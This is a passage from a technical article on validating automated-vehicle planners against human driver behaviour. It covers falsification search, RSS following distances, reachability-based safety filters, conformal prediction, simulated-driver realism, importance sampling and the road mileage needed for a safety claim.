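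log P(h₁) + log P(h₂) + … + log P(h_N)

where each P is the probability of that action in the situation at that moment. A run that ends safely receives a large penalty, which is smaller the closer the road users came to colliding, so the search can tell when it is getting warmer.

Suppose a merging car will be hit if the driver behind either suddenly accelerates hard, with probability 0.001, or fails to respond in four successive time steps, with probability 0.3 at each step. The slow response has a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, so it is about eight times as likely as the sudden acceleration. The search should report the slow response, which is probably also the more useful fault to fix.

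In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) tried the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. They searched for failures with tree search and with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer simulator runs.

Adaptive stress testing is closely related to the δ search. Under the maximum-entropy driver model, the logarithm of a drive's probability is its learned reward minus a constant. If the car's plan is fixed, the most likely colliding drive is therefore the one with the highest learned reward, which is also the first collision to become admissible as δ grows. Unlike the δ search, adaptive stress testing can run the full simulation, with the car replanning as the driver deviates.

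Both methods use the driver model to rank failures. If the model underestimates how often drivers look at their phones, the search will rank the resulting crashes too low. The probability of the most likely failure can also understate the total probability of failure, since many less likely routes to a crash may add up to more.

### Training a driver to cause trouble

A search can also learn from each simulation how to generate more difficult driver behaviour. Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese (2021), in *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge*, trained a neural network to defeat an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The network set the starting speed and gap, and five periods of constant acceleration or braking for the front car over 30 seconds. It received a larger reward when the cruise control violated its specification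 more severely.

Left to itself, such an adversary will learn to start the cars so close together that nobody could prevent a crash. The researchers ruled this out by requiring enough room for the following car to stop, even if the front car braked as hard as it could:

gap > v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

where v and b are the speed and maximum braking of the following car, and u and c are those of the front car. The cruise control could brake at only 3.5 m/s², against about 7.9 m/s² for the front car. If both are travelling at 30 m/s, the gap has to be at least 71 metres. At any shorter distance a crash would show the limits of the brakes, not a fault in the software.

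A network trained without this kind of prior knowledge found the obvious failure, in which the front car immediately brakes fully, and so did a conventional optimiser working on a simplified model of the cruise control. The network with prior knowledge found a less obvious sequence that began in a safe position, ended in a collision after about 16 seconds and violated the specification more severely. This is a good argument for learned adversaries, since a tester probably wouldn't have thought of the sequence. It is weaker evidence about commercial cruise control, because the researchers tested a standard textbook controller in a simple simulation.

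Favrin and colleagues constrain the front driver to what is physically possible, not to how people usually drive, so their result doesn't show whether anyone drives like that. An adversary that could make only small changes to the choices of a learned driver model, such as the one in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, would be less able to produce strange behaviour, but it would also be limited by any gaps in the model's training data.

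### Reading a failure and an empty search

A collision in a search is evidence of a fault, but the engineer should check it before redesigning anything. The first check is to rerun the encounter with the planner replanning normally and with realistic brakes, tyres and sensor delays. If the collision disappears, the car's safety in that encounter depends on detecting the driver's deviation in time, which should be tested separately. If the collision remains, the engineer should compare the driver's behaviour with recordings of real drivers. If real drivers behave similarly, the failure needs a fix, and the engineer can keep the encounter as a test for every later version of the software.

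A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. Sohani and colleagues point out that no procedure can settle every falsification problem, and that their tool may miss a failure. If 1 scene in 100,000 leads to a crash, 10,000 random runs have about a 90% chance of finding no crash. A search guided by a score should do better if the score falls steadily as scenes get closer to the failure, but not if the failure is isolated, such as a neural network's error on one shade of orange.

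Engineers can test the search by planting a fault in the planner and checking that the search finds it, much as Chen and colleagues did when they removed the collision-avoidance rule. Success shows that the search can find faults of that kind, but it doesn't rule out others. Sadigh writes that falsification is not enough for designing safe controllers.

Designing for implausible driver behaviour can make a planner too cautious. A planner that leaves room for drivers who switch between hard braking and hard acceleration every half-second may freeze in heavy traffic. Every reported failure should therefore include a measure of how far the driver had to depart from normal behaviour, such as the δ at which the collision first appears or the probability of the driver's actions. A collision at δ = 0.025 deserves attention before one at 0.11, if both values come from the same reward function.

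## Guaranteeing safety for all behaviour within stated limits

A falsification search tests only some of the driver behaviour it allows, so it can miss dangerous behaviour. A proof can cover all of it if the engineer first states limits on what a driver can do. The planner then needs an escape manoeuvre that works whether the driver in the next lane brakes, holds speed or accelerates within those limits, so it doesn't have to predict correctly which the driver will do.

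The limits determine a reachable set, which contains every state the other vehicle could be in after a given time. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second, it will be between 16 and 21 metres ahead of where it started. After three seconds, it could be anywhere between 25 metres, where it would have stopped, and 69 metres, so the stretch of road it could occupy has grown from 5 metres to 44. A planner that only avoids such sets soon has no road left to use and freezes, much like Trautman and Krause's robot. Practical methods therefore also account for how the automated car can react, or rule out some behaviour as unreasonable or illegal.

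### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the best-known rules of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They accept that no car can guarantee it will never be in a collision, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape if its neighbours drive into it, so they aim for a car that never causes one. They base the rules on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, and they define "reasonable" numerically.

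The simplest rule is for following another car. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. During its response time t, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to a, so it covers

v_r × t + ½ × a × t²

and reaches a speed of v_r + a × t. It then brakes at b or harder, and needs at most (v_r + a × t)² / (2b) to stop. The front car, braking at no more than B, travels at least v_f² / (2B) before it stops. The safe distance is the difference:

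d = v_r × t + ½ × a × t² + (v_r + a × t)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if that is negative. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car,

d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. If the gap starts out safe, then at the first moment it stops being safe it is exactly d, which is enough for both cars to stop without touching. The rear car therefore either gets back to a safe gap or halts without a collision, and the same argument then applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023)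 proves this rule in a theorem prover, software that checks every step.

The proof depends on the limit assumed for the front car's braking. If the designer sets this limit at 6 m/s², the rule permits a gap of 48.2 metres, which is 8.3 metres too short if the front car brakes at 8 m/s². A rear car braking at only the required minimum of 4 m/s² would then hit the front car at about 8 m/s. Braking at 4.7 m/s² would avoid the collision.

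A higher limit is safer but requires a longer gap between cars. The table shows how many 5-metre cars an hour could use one lane at 20 m/s if they all kept the required gap.

| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| No limit | 81.5 m | 830 |

Without a limit on braking, the rule treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the limits, because these limits determine what each driver may assume about the others.

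The rules also cover sideways movement. Two cars are in danger only if both the gap along the road and the gap across it are unsafe, so driving side by side in separate lanes is allowed, but moving over into a short gap is not. With the numbers above, a car joining a lane where everyone is travelling at 20 m/s needs 56.5 metres both ahead and behind. An automated car that responds in half a second and can always brake at 6 m/s² needs only 22 metres ahead, but better software can't shorten the gap it needs behind, which depends on the human driver's reactions.

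The planner therefore still assumes that the driver behind will respond, but the assumption is weaker. It no longer assumes that this driver will make room, only that they will start braking within a second if the merging car brakes. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds would need 65 metres, even without accelerating. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust, but rejected it because a car following that rule would block traffic.

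*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the rules more as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than as instructions for driving. They are therefore useful for judging any planner, including an end-to-end system, because the check needs only the cars' positions and speeds and the planned motion.

### Collision avoidance as a pursuit game

A formula like this exists only for simple movements. When two cars can both steer and brake, engineers can use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute the boundary between safe and unsafe states numerically. This method treats the encounter as a pursuit game in which the human driver tries to cause a collision and the automated car tries to avoid one. A state is unsafe if the human has a strategy that leads to a collision whatever the automated car does.

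The computation starts from the states in which the cars are touching and works backwards. It gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest gap that will occur if both sides play as well as they can. In a simplified version with discrete time steps,

V(x) = the smaller of (the gap at x) and (max over a of min over h of V(next state))

where a and h are the controls of the automated car and the human. If V is positive, the automated car can escape. If it is zero or negative, the human can force a collision.

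If the two cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, with no response delay, the human's most dangerous action is to brake at 8 m/s², which takes 25 metres to stop. The automated car's best response is to brake at 4 m/s², which takes 50 metres, so the boundary is a gap of 25 metres. At a gap of 30 metres, V is 5 because the cars stop 5 metres apart. At 20 metres, V is negative because they collide.

Working backwards gives a less cautious result than keeping the automated car out of every place the human could reach, because it accounts for the car's ability to react at each moment. If the human starts to swerve, the car can swerve too.

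A safety filter uses V to decide when to overrule the planner. While V is above a small margin, the planner drives as it likes. Once V falls to the margin, the filter permits only controls that satisfy

min over h of (rate of change of V) ≥ 0

which means that V won't fall even if the human does the worst thing possible. Several controls usually satisfy this, and the filter can pick the one closest to the planner's choice.

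### Swapping lanes with a hostile driver

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) built such a filter into a full-size experimental car. In each trial, two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance, as cars do where traffic joins and leaves a motorway. The planner used a probabilistic model of the human and replanned about three times a second, while the controller containing the filter ran a hundred times a second.

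The other car was either a virtual car that a person steered by joystick or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car. Average speeds were about 8 m/s with the virtual car and 4 m/s with the small one. The people driving these cars could be careless, and they swerved blindly into the path of the full-size car.

The researchers compared three controllers. One followed the planner's path without reacting to the swerving car. Another switched to the strongest possible evasive action whenever V got too low, and it swung far outside its lane. The filter swerved and braked only as much as necessary. Over repeated trials, it was almost as safe as the switching controller, as measured by V, and almost as smooth as the path-following controller. In a separate simulation, a planner that assumed the human would keep the same speed and direction collided when the human curved into its lane, while the filtered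 car avoided a collision.

Leung and colleagues report that the car avoided collisions even when the other driver meant to cause one. But V still fell below zero in these encounters, which the theory rules out. In one case it dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, so a perfectly hostile driver could have made the cars overlap by about 30 centimetres. The calculation had assumed that the car's steering could change instantly, but turning it from one limit to the other takes about two seconds, so the proof, though correct under that assumption, didn't apply to the real car.

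A larger margin wouldn't have solved this. Two cars side by side at 8 m/s already have a V of about 0.5, so a margin above that would have stopped the car from swapping lanes even with a cooperative driver. Modelling the steering properly would have been better, but it would have added an eighth quantity to the state. The grid for seven quantities already had about 10 million points and took 70 hours to compute. Adding an eighth with nine grid values would multiply the number of points by nine.

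The grid also covered only speeds up to 12 m/s and a single other car. Leung and colleagues handled a roadside wall separately, and two constraints that can each be satisfied alone may conflict when the car must obey both. The experiments are good evidence that a filter can work on real hardware without spoiling the planner's driving, but much weaker evidence that it would do so at motorway speeds or among many cars.

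### Checking each plan against everything the law allows

On an ordinary two-way road, the physical limits on other drivers' behaviour are too loose to be useful. Two cars 30 metres apart, approaching each other at 14 m/s each, will pass in about a second. Either driver could cross the centre line in that time, so no plan is safe against everything physically possible. People drive on such roads because they expect others to stay in their lane.

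Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, use traffic law to set the limits. They call a car legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. In online verification, software in the car checks each plan during the drive. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that this is necessary because traffic situations vary too much to verify them all in advance.

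In outline, the planner proposes the car's next stretch of motion, and the verifier adds a fail-safe plan to the end of it, such as braking to a halt at the side of the road. The verifier also computes every place that other road users could legally occupy at each moment. If the proposal and its fail-safe plan both avoid those places at those moments, the car carries out the proposal. Otherwise it follows the fail-safe plan from the last proposal that passed this check.

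For example, a car approaching a junction at 10 m/s and able to brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If it has found no verified way across by the time it is 10 metres from the junction, it starts a braking manoeuvre that it has already verified, so it doesn't have to plan one in an emergency.

The fail-safe plan also makes it possible to guarantee safety with no time limit by checking only a few seconds ahead, because a car that has stopped where it is allowed to stand remains legally safe for as long as it stays there. In a related paper, Pek and a co-author write that the weaknesses of earlier methods include a lack of fallback plans, a lack of guarantees over an unlimited time, and computation too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second or more. Althoff and Dolan (2014) had already tested online verification in a real car in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles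 Using Reachability Analysis*, but their guarantee covered only the behaviour they had modelled.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested their verifier in simulations meant to resemble everyday traffic. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an announcement from their university, TUM in Munich, Matthias Althoff says that the verifier prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not reduce driving performance. This is encouraging, but it is the developers' own summary of simulated tests, and the announcement gives no figures for how often the car had to fall back on its fail-safe plan.

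A check like this would probably have prevented the Zoox crash of April 2025. Stopping after edging out of a driveway is legal, so the verifier should have rejected any path that relied on the other car to keep moving. The check would have helped less in the 2022 Cruise crash, where the oncoming driver was speeding and ignored the lane markings. A legally safe car can be in such a crash without violating its guarantee.

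Responsibility-Sensitive Safety tries to cover some of these cases by also requiring the car to avoid a collision when another driver breaks the rules, if it can do so without causing another collision. But to plan an evasive manoeuvre, the car has to predict what the offending driver will do next, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues simply extrapolate from that driver's current speed and acceleration. The proof does not guarantee that such a manoeuvre exists.

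### Who decides what is reasonable

The engineering association IEEE publishes the main industry standard on such limits, IEEE 2846-2022. For certain traffic scenarios, it defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable behaviors of other road users" that developers must consider. IEEE's working group states that the standard doesn't cover errors in prediction and perception, and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system in every scenario.

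An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds further scenarios and road users. According to a status report from IEEE (2026), the approved draft was on sale in May 2026, and the formal version was due that summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025, recommends ways for developers to identify the scenarios that apply to their car, find and validate numerical values for the assumptions, and update the assumptions as a scenario unfolds.

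In practice, "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour is whatever falls within the limits a developer chooses. If the developer assumes that front cars brake at no more than 6 m/s², the guarantee doesn't cover an emergency stop at 8 m/s², even though most cars can brake that hard on a dry road. Measurements can inform these limits, and the working group has published a review of standards, regulations and research on how road users move, but the developer must still decide how much behaviour to cover. Assuming that drivers obey the posted speed limit leaves out real drivers, such as the speeders in Sohani and colleagues' recordings, but if the developer allows for all of them, the car must wait for larger gaps.

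Recordings of ordinary traffic also contain few emergencies, so the hardest braking in the data may be well below what drivers will do when a child runs out. And a limit that covers nearly everything can still fail often across a fleet. If 99.9% of hard stops stay within the limit and a fleet follows cars through 10,000 hard stops a day, about ten a day will exceed it. (These numbers are invented. Few such stops would end in a collision, because the following car can usually brake harder than its assumed minimum.)

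Someone therefore has to decide how much risk to leave out. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. In May 2026, the IEEE group's voting members were eight companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attended occasionally as observers. The companies have the data and the engineers, and a shared minimum is better than private assumptions that nobody can compare. But several of them gain from limits that let their cars keep moving, and other people affected by those limits, such as cyclists and ordinary drivers, have no vote.

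### Learning the limits from data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns recorded prediction errors into a limit with a known failure rate. Engineers take N recorded encounters that they did not use to train the predictor. For each one, they measure the largest distance between the predicted path and the path the person took. They sort these errors and choose the k-th smallest as a radius r, where

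k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and α is the failure rate they will accept. Around each new prediction the planner then draws a tube of radius r and stays out of it. The guarantee is that

P(the person stays inside the tube) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 recordings and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest error. The new encounter's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This works for any predictor, because a bad one produces a wider tube.

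The argument holds only if the encounters are exchangeable, meaning that the recorded encounters and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. There must be no way to distinguish the new encounter from the old ones in advance.

Even when that holds, the guarantee is only an average over all encounters. A 90% guarantee is satisfied if nine drivers in ten always stay inside the tube and the tenth never does. Guaranteeing a very low failure rate also requires a lot of data. At α = 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 encounters, and with exactly that many, the radius is the largest recorded error.

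### When the planner changes the drivers

Exchangeability fails if the planner's behaviour changes what people do. For example, engineers might record encounters with a cautious car that always leaves wide gaps. Other drivers hold their speed, the prediction errors are small, and the method gives a radius of one metre. When the engineers install that radius, the car can merge into tighter gaps. Drivers respond by braking or closing the gap, and their paths differ from the predictions by three metres. The guarantee held only for traffic around the old planner, so it does not cover how drivers respond to the new one.

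Recording new data doesn't immediately solve the problem, because a new radius changes the car's plan, which again changes how people drive. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the cycle until it settles, collecting new encounters each time under the latest controller. They prove that it converges if each round changes people's behaviour by less than the round before. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, they report success rates up to 9.6% better than other conformal methods. However, the safety guarantee they aim for applies only once the cycle has settled, and on a real road the car would have to drive among people before then.

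Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee at every round. Before changing the plan, they enlarge the radius to allow for the reaction it might cause:

new radius ≥ q + β × (largest change in the car's controls)

Here q is the radius that the latest data would give, and β (unrelated to the rationality coefficient) limits how far people's paths can shift for each unit of change in the controls. The new plan depends on the new radius, so the planner must find both together. Suppose the old radius is 2 metres, the data give q = 1 metre, and each metre of change in the radius can shift people's paths by at most 0.25 metres. A new radius of 1.2 metres is then enough, because reducing the radius by 0.8 metres can shift people's paths by at most 0.2 metres, and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

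The test used a simulated car and pedestrian, with 1,000 encounters per round and a target of keeping 90% of pedestrians inside the tube. By design, the predictor did not account for the pedestrian's reaction to the car. With the standard method, the share of pedestrians who stayed inside the tube fell to almost zero. Recalibrating without the additional allowance also brought the share close to zero in the early rounds, though it later recovered. The new method kept the share at or above the target while shrinking the radius to about 0.78.

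This test clearly shows that the standard guarantee can fail almost completely, but leaving the tube does not necessarily mean a collision. The simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, so many of its departures from the tube were probably harmless. A driver who speeds up to close a gap would leave the tube in a more dangerous direction. In a second test, with simulated quadcopters, all the methods avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other aircraft having learned to avoid collisions themselves.

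The new guarantee also depends on knowing β, which is itself a driver model because it measures how strongly people react to the car. The proof assumes that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in a person's path. This assumption often fails during merging. An undecided driver may brake if the car moves over at one moment but accelerate if it moves over half a second later. For such a driver, no moderate value of β is large enough, and a very large one makes the tube too wide to be useful.

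Traffic can also change for reasons unrelated to the latest plan. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which develops another robust form of conformal prediction, lists traffic density, visibility, social norms and interactions between road users among the causes. Drivers' behaviour would also shift, more slowly, if they learned over months that a fleet always yields. Operators should therefore not rely on a conformal guarantee after any software update that changes how the car merges until they have confirmed it with new recordings.

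### What the caution costs

Limits wide enough to include rare behaviour make the car more cautious in ordinary driving. A car that stays 56.5 metres behind the car ahead at 20 m/s leaves a gap of 2.8 seconds, and other drivers are likely to move into it. Each time they do, the gap becomes unsafe and the car has to brake. At a busy junction, a car that allows for every legal action may wait until the traffic thins out.

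The usual reply is that a filter needs to act only when the car is close to an unsafe state, so the planner can merge and negotiate freely the rest of the time. Leung and colleagues' comparison supports this, since their filter reduced smoothness only slightly. The planner can also keep a detailed driver model for efficiency, and widen its predictions when that model stops fitting, without making the filter depend on either.

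The reply is much weaker in dense traffic, where cars are near the boundary most of the time. In the pursuit-game example the boundary was 25 metres, but a car following one second behind at 20 m/s has a gap of only 20 metres, so its filter would brake almost constantly. Even in Leung and colleagues' lane swaps, a human driving slightly to one side of their own lane could make the automated car swerve. Better brakes and steering move the boundary closer because the car can wait longer before it must act. Assuming tighter limits on other people's behaviour also moves it closer, but brings back the risk that someone exceeds those limits.

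Engineers should log every intervention by the filter, along with the planner's prediction at the time. If the filter often has to act because drivers fail to yield as expected, the driver model is probably wrong, and engineers can see this in the log before it leads to a crash.

Leung and colleagues doubt that absolute safety is realistic on a crowded road. They suggest that when no action is guaranteed to avoid a collision, the controller should use the value V to measure how severe a collision would be. It would then choose the action with the least harmful worst case, such as a glancing contact at similar speeds instead of a direct impact.

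## Measuring failure rates with simulated drivers and road data

If no planner can be absolutely safe on a crowded road, engineers have to measure how often it fails. They can estimate this in simulation by drawing N encounters at random, with each kind of driver as common as on the road, and counting the k that end in failure. The estimated failure rate is k/N, with a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so 100 failures give a figure accurate to roughly 10%. Getting 100 failures takes about 100 million runs if the planner fails in 1 encounter in a million.

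Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error. Suppose a merge is safe only if the driver behind responds within 1.7 seconds, and two simulators both use a median response time of one second. If response times are lognormal, one driver in 250 responds too late when the log standard deviation is 0.2, and one in 26 when it is 0.3. Each simulator's failure rate can be estimated very precisely, but the two rates differ by a factor of about ten because they depend on the slowest few drivers, whom recordings cover worst.

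### Recorded, rule-based and learned drivers

The simplest way to simulate other drivers is to replay the paths that people drove. Recorded drivers can't react to the automated car, so this works only in scenes where they don't have to. If the automated car brakes at 3 m/s² where the car in the recording held its speed, a replayed follower 10 metres behind will run into it 2.6 seconds later, when almost any real driver would have braked. The opposite error is more dangerous. A recorded driver who slowed to let someone in will slow again for the automated car, however abruptly it merges. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Li, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires simulated drivers to respond to arbitrary behaviour by the automated car.

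Rule-based drivers do respond. In the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule for following another car,

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

where v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed they would like, s the gap, s* the gap they would like, s₀ the gap when stopped, T the preferred time gap, Δv the closing speed, a the driver's usual acceleration and b comfortable braking. Take v₀ = 30 m/s, s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². If a driver travelling at 20 m/s suddenly has a car 15 metres ahead that is going 10 m/s slower, the formula makes the driver brake at 52 m/s² without any delay. That is more than five times what ordinary tyres can provide. Unless engineers cap the braking and add a reaction time, the simulator will record a dangerous merge as a safe one.

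Level-k drivers also choose when to change lanes. In *Game-Theoretic and Set-Based Methods for Safe Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, Li (2021) filled a simulated highway with 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, based on proportions estimated in an experiment on human reasoning. Simulating 200 seconds of traffic with 30 cars took less than a second of computing time, so engineers can run very large tests.

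These drivers may crash too often, though. Li also built an intersection simulator with leader–follower drivers. With ten cars at a five-way junction, everyone got through safely in 84% of trials, and the rest ended in collisions or deadlocks. Li acknowledges that both happened more often than in real traffic. Penalising collisions more would reduce them, but it would cause more deadlocks and might make the traffic too cautious to produce difficult tests. A simulator whose drivers collide this often is unsuitable for measuring a failure that happens once in a million encounters.

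Learned simulated drivers are neural networks, usually trained on recorded traffic, so they have few near-crashes to learn from.

### How researchers score realism

The best-known measure of realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for simulated road users. According to *UniMM* (2025), a simulator receives one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Software then uses those versions to calculate how likely the recorded behaviour was. For example, if a car's speed falls in the same narrow range as the recorded speed in 24 of the 32 versions, the recorded speed has a likelihood of about 0.75.

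*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists nine such measurements. Four cover speed, acceleration and turning. Three cover collisions, the distance to the nearest object and the time to collision, and two cover how well cars keep to the road. A weighted average combines them into a score between 0 and 1. Collisions count for more than the other measurements, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

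On the 2025 test server, simulated drivers that kept a constant velocity scored 0.40, while the learned model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) scored 0.71. SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.65 on the 2024 version, so fairly simple rules can come close to a good score.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares the realism scores of learned drivers. Drivers trained only by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.68, and adding a little human data raised this to 0.725. A model trained on 52 days of human driving scored highest, at 0.755, but had a worse collision rate. A higher realism score therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate of how often cars crash.

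The score also doesn't directly test how simulated drivers respond to an unusual car, because it compares them with what happened in the recording. No recording shows what the same people would have done if an automated car had cut in abruptly. A simulator could score well on ordinary traffic and still make every driver yield to such a car. To test these responses, engineers have to make the simulated car drive unusually and compare how the simulated drivers react with how real people have reacted to a car that drives the same way.

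### Testing a planner against its own driver model

A planner will pass a test in which the simulated drivers follow the model it plans with. Suppose the planner merges only when its driver model puts the chance of failure below ε. If the simulator uses the same model, then apart from sampling error,

measured failure rate = P_model(failure | the planner merges) < ε

The test results do not depend on P_real(failure | the planner merges), which is the rate that matters. For example, the earlier planner's model predicts that 1 driver in 20,000 will fail to yield, when the true rate is 1 in 500. A million simulated merges would produce about 50 failures, as the model predicts, compared with about 2,000 in a million merges among real drivers.

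Li's highway tests show a milder form of this problem. Li tested two existing planners, one based on a leader–follower game and one on a decision tree, in 10,000 simulated drives at each traffic density. Both planners avoided safety violations when all the other cars were level-0 drivers, who never change lanes, but committed many in the mixed traffic. The test car and another car often moved into the same lane at the same moment. The simulator made this worse by forcing cars to complete any lane change they had started, so the violation rates are probably too high. Even so, the results among level-0 drivers were a poor guide to how the planners would do among other drivers.

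Tuning can create the same circularity. Li also used the simulator to choose two settings of the decision-tree planner, balancing safety violations against speed. That is a reasonable way to improve a planner, but engineers then need different simulated drivers to test it.

Before testing a planner, engineers should freeze its software and settings and record the failure rate they predict. They should test it against several driver models that nobody used to design or tune it. These models should differ from the planner's own driver model in both structure and training data, because two networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, such as overestimating how often drivers yield. The tests should include distracted drivers and drivers who refuse to yield, and engineers should report every result. If three models give failure rates of 1 in 20,000, 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 800,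 reporting only the average would hide the most important finding, that the failure rate depends on the driver model.

Tests with human participants can then show which of these models is closest to real drivers' behavior. Participants meet the automated car in a driving simulator or on a test track without knowing what it will do, and engineers compare their response times and yielding rates with the models' predictions. These tests are too small to measure rare failures, since 300 encounters without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1%. But 300 encounters are enough to show that people yield 80% of the time when a model predicts 95%. The encounters should be spread across many people, because repeated encounters with the same ten drivers reveal little about how drivers differ.

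Finally, engineers compare the models with encounters on the road, at first with a safety driver in the car. If the held-out models predict that 2% to 5% of drivers will speed up when the car starts to merge, and 12% do, none of the models is good enough. The engineers have to correct the models and check the new versions against encounters that haven't been used yet. They also have to repeat the comparison after the car enters service, because drivers may respond differently as they learn how it behaves.

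### Making rare crashes common in simulation

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous behaviour more often than it occurs and then correcting for the exaggeration. If p(h) is the probability of driver behaviour h on the road and q(h) is its probability in the simulator, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of p(h)/q(h) over the runs that fail

Suppose a driver is distracted in 1 encounter in 1,000, a distracted driver crashes 2% of the time, and attentive drivers never crash. The true crash rate is 1 in 50,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, there is an 82% chance of seeing no crash at all. Now let the simulator make half the drivers distracted. About 5,000 runs have a distracted driver, and about 100 of them end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is

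100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 1 in 50,000

Its standard error is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs for the same accuracy.

Importance sampling can also give wrong estimates. Suppose attentive drivers do crash, in 1 encounter in 100,000, and so account for a third of the true crash rate. The 5,000 runs with attentive drivers have a 95% chance of containing no such crash, and the estimate is then a third too low, with nothing in the results to show it. If one such crash does occur, it gets a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about seven times the true rate. The method works well only if the engineers already know how crashes happen. It also takes p(h) from a driver model, which may be wrong. If drivers are actually distracted in 1 encounter in 200, the original estimate is five times too low.

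In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the simulated drivers learned from the rare moments that affected safety. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks among virtual traffic, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary sampling. Weighting the results kept the estimates unbiased, but only relative to the researchers' model of normal driving.

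*TeraSim* (2025) measured the crash rate of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The planner received perfect information about its surroundings but still crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. A gap that large probably reflects real weaknesses in the planner, but the exact ratio depends on the simulated traffic. Testing human drivers in the same simulated traffic would show how much of the gap comes from the simulator.

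### How many miles are enough

Road data include real drivers' responses, but rare events require enormous distances. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is exp(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars cause no more than one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for all driving in the United States. After one death, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate becomes 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, so the fleet needs 470 million miles in total.

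The number of miles needed also depends on what is counted. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted drivers involved in fatal crashes, excluding motorways, in four metropolitan areas where Waymo operates. There were 4,895 in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. On that measure, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show a rate no higher than this. Waymo and other operators reported no fatal crashes in the period studied, but Waymo's 50 million driverless miles are too few to rule out a rate of up to 6 per 100 million.

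By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which it says is still too few to compare deaths. Waymo can only reach such a large total by combining miles from many software versions. But a new version can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not reveal, as the school-bus recall showed.

### Fleet crash rates and their critics

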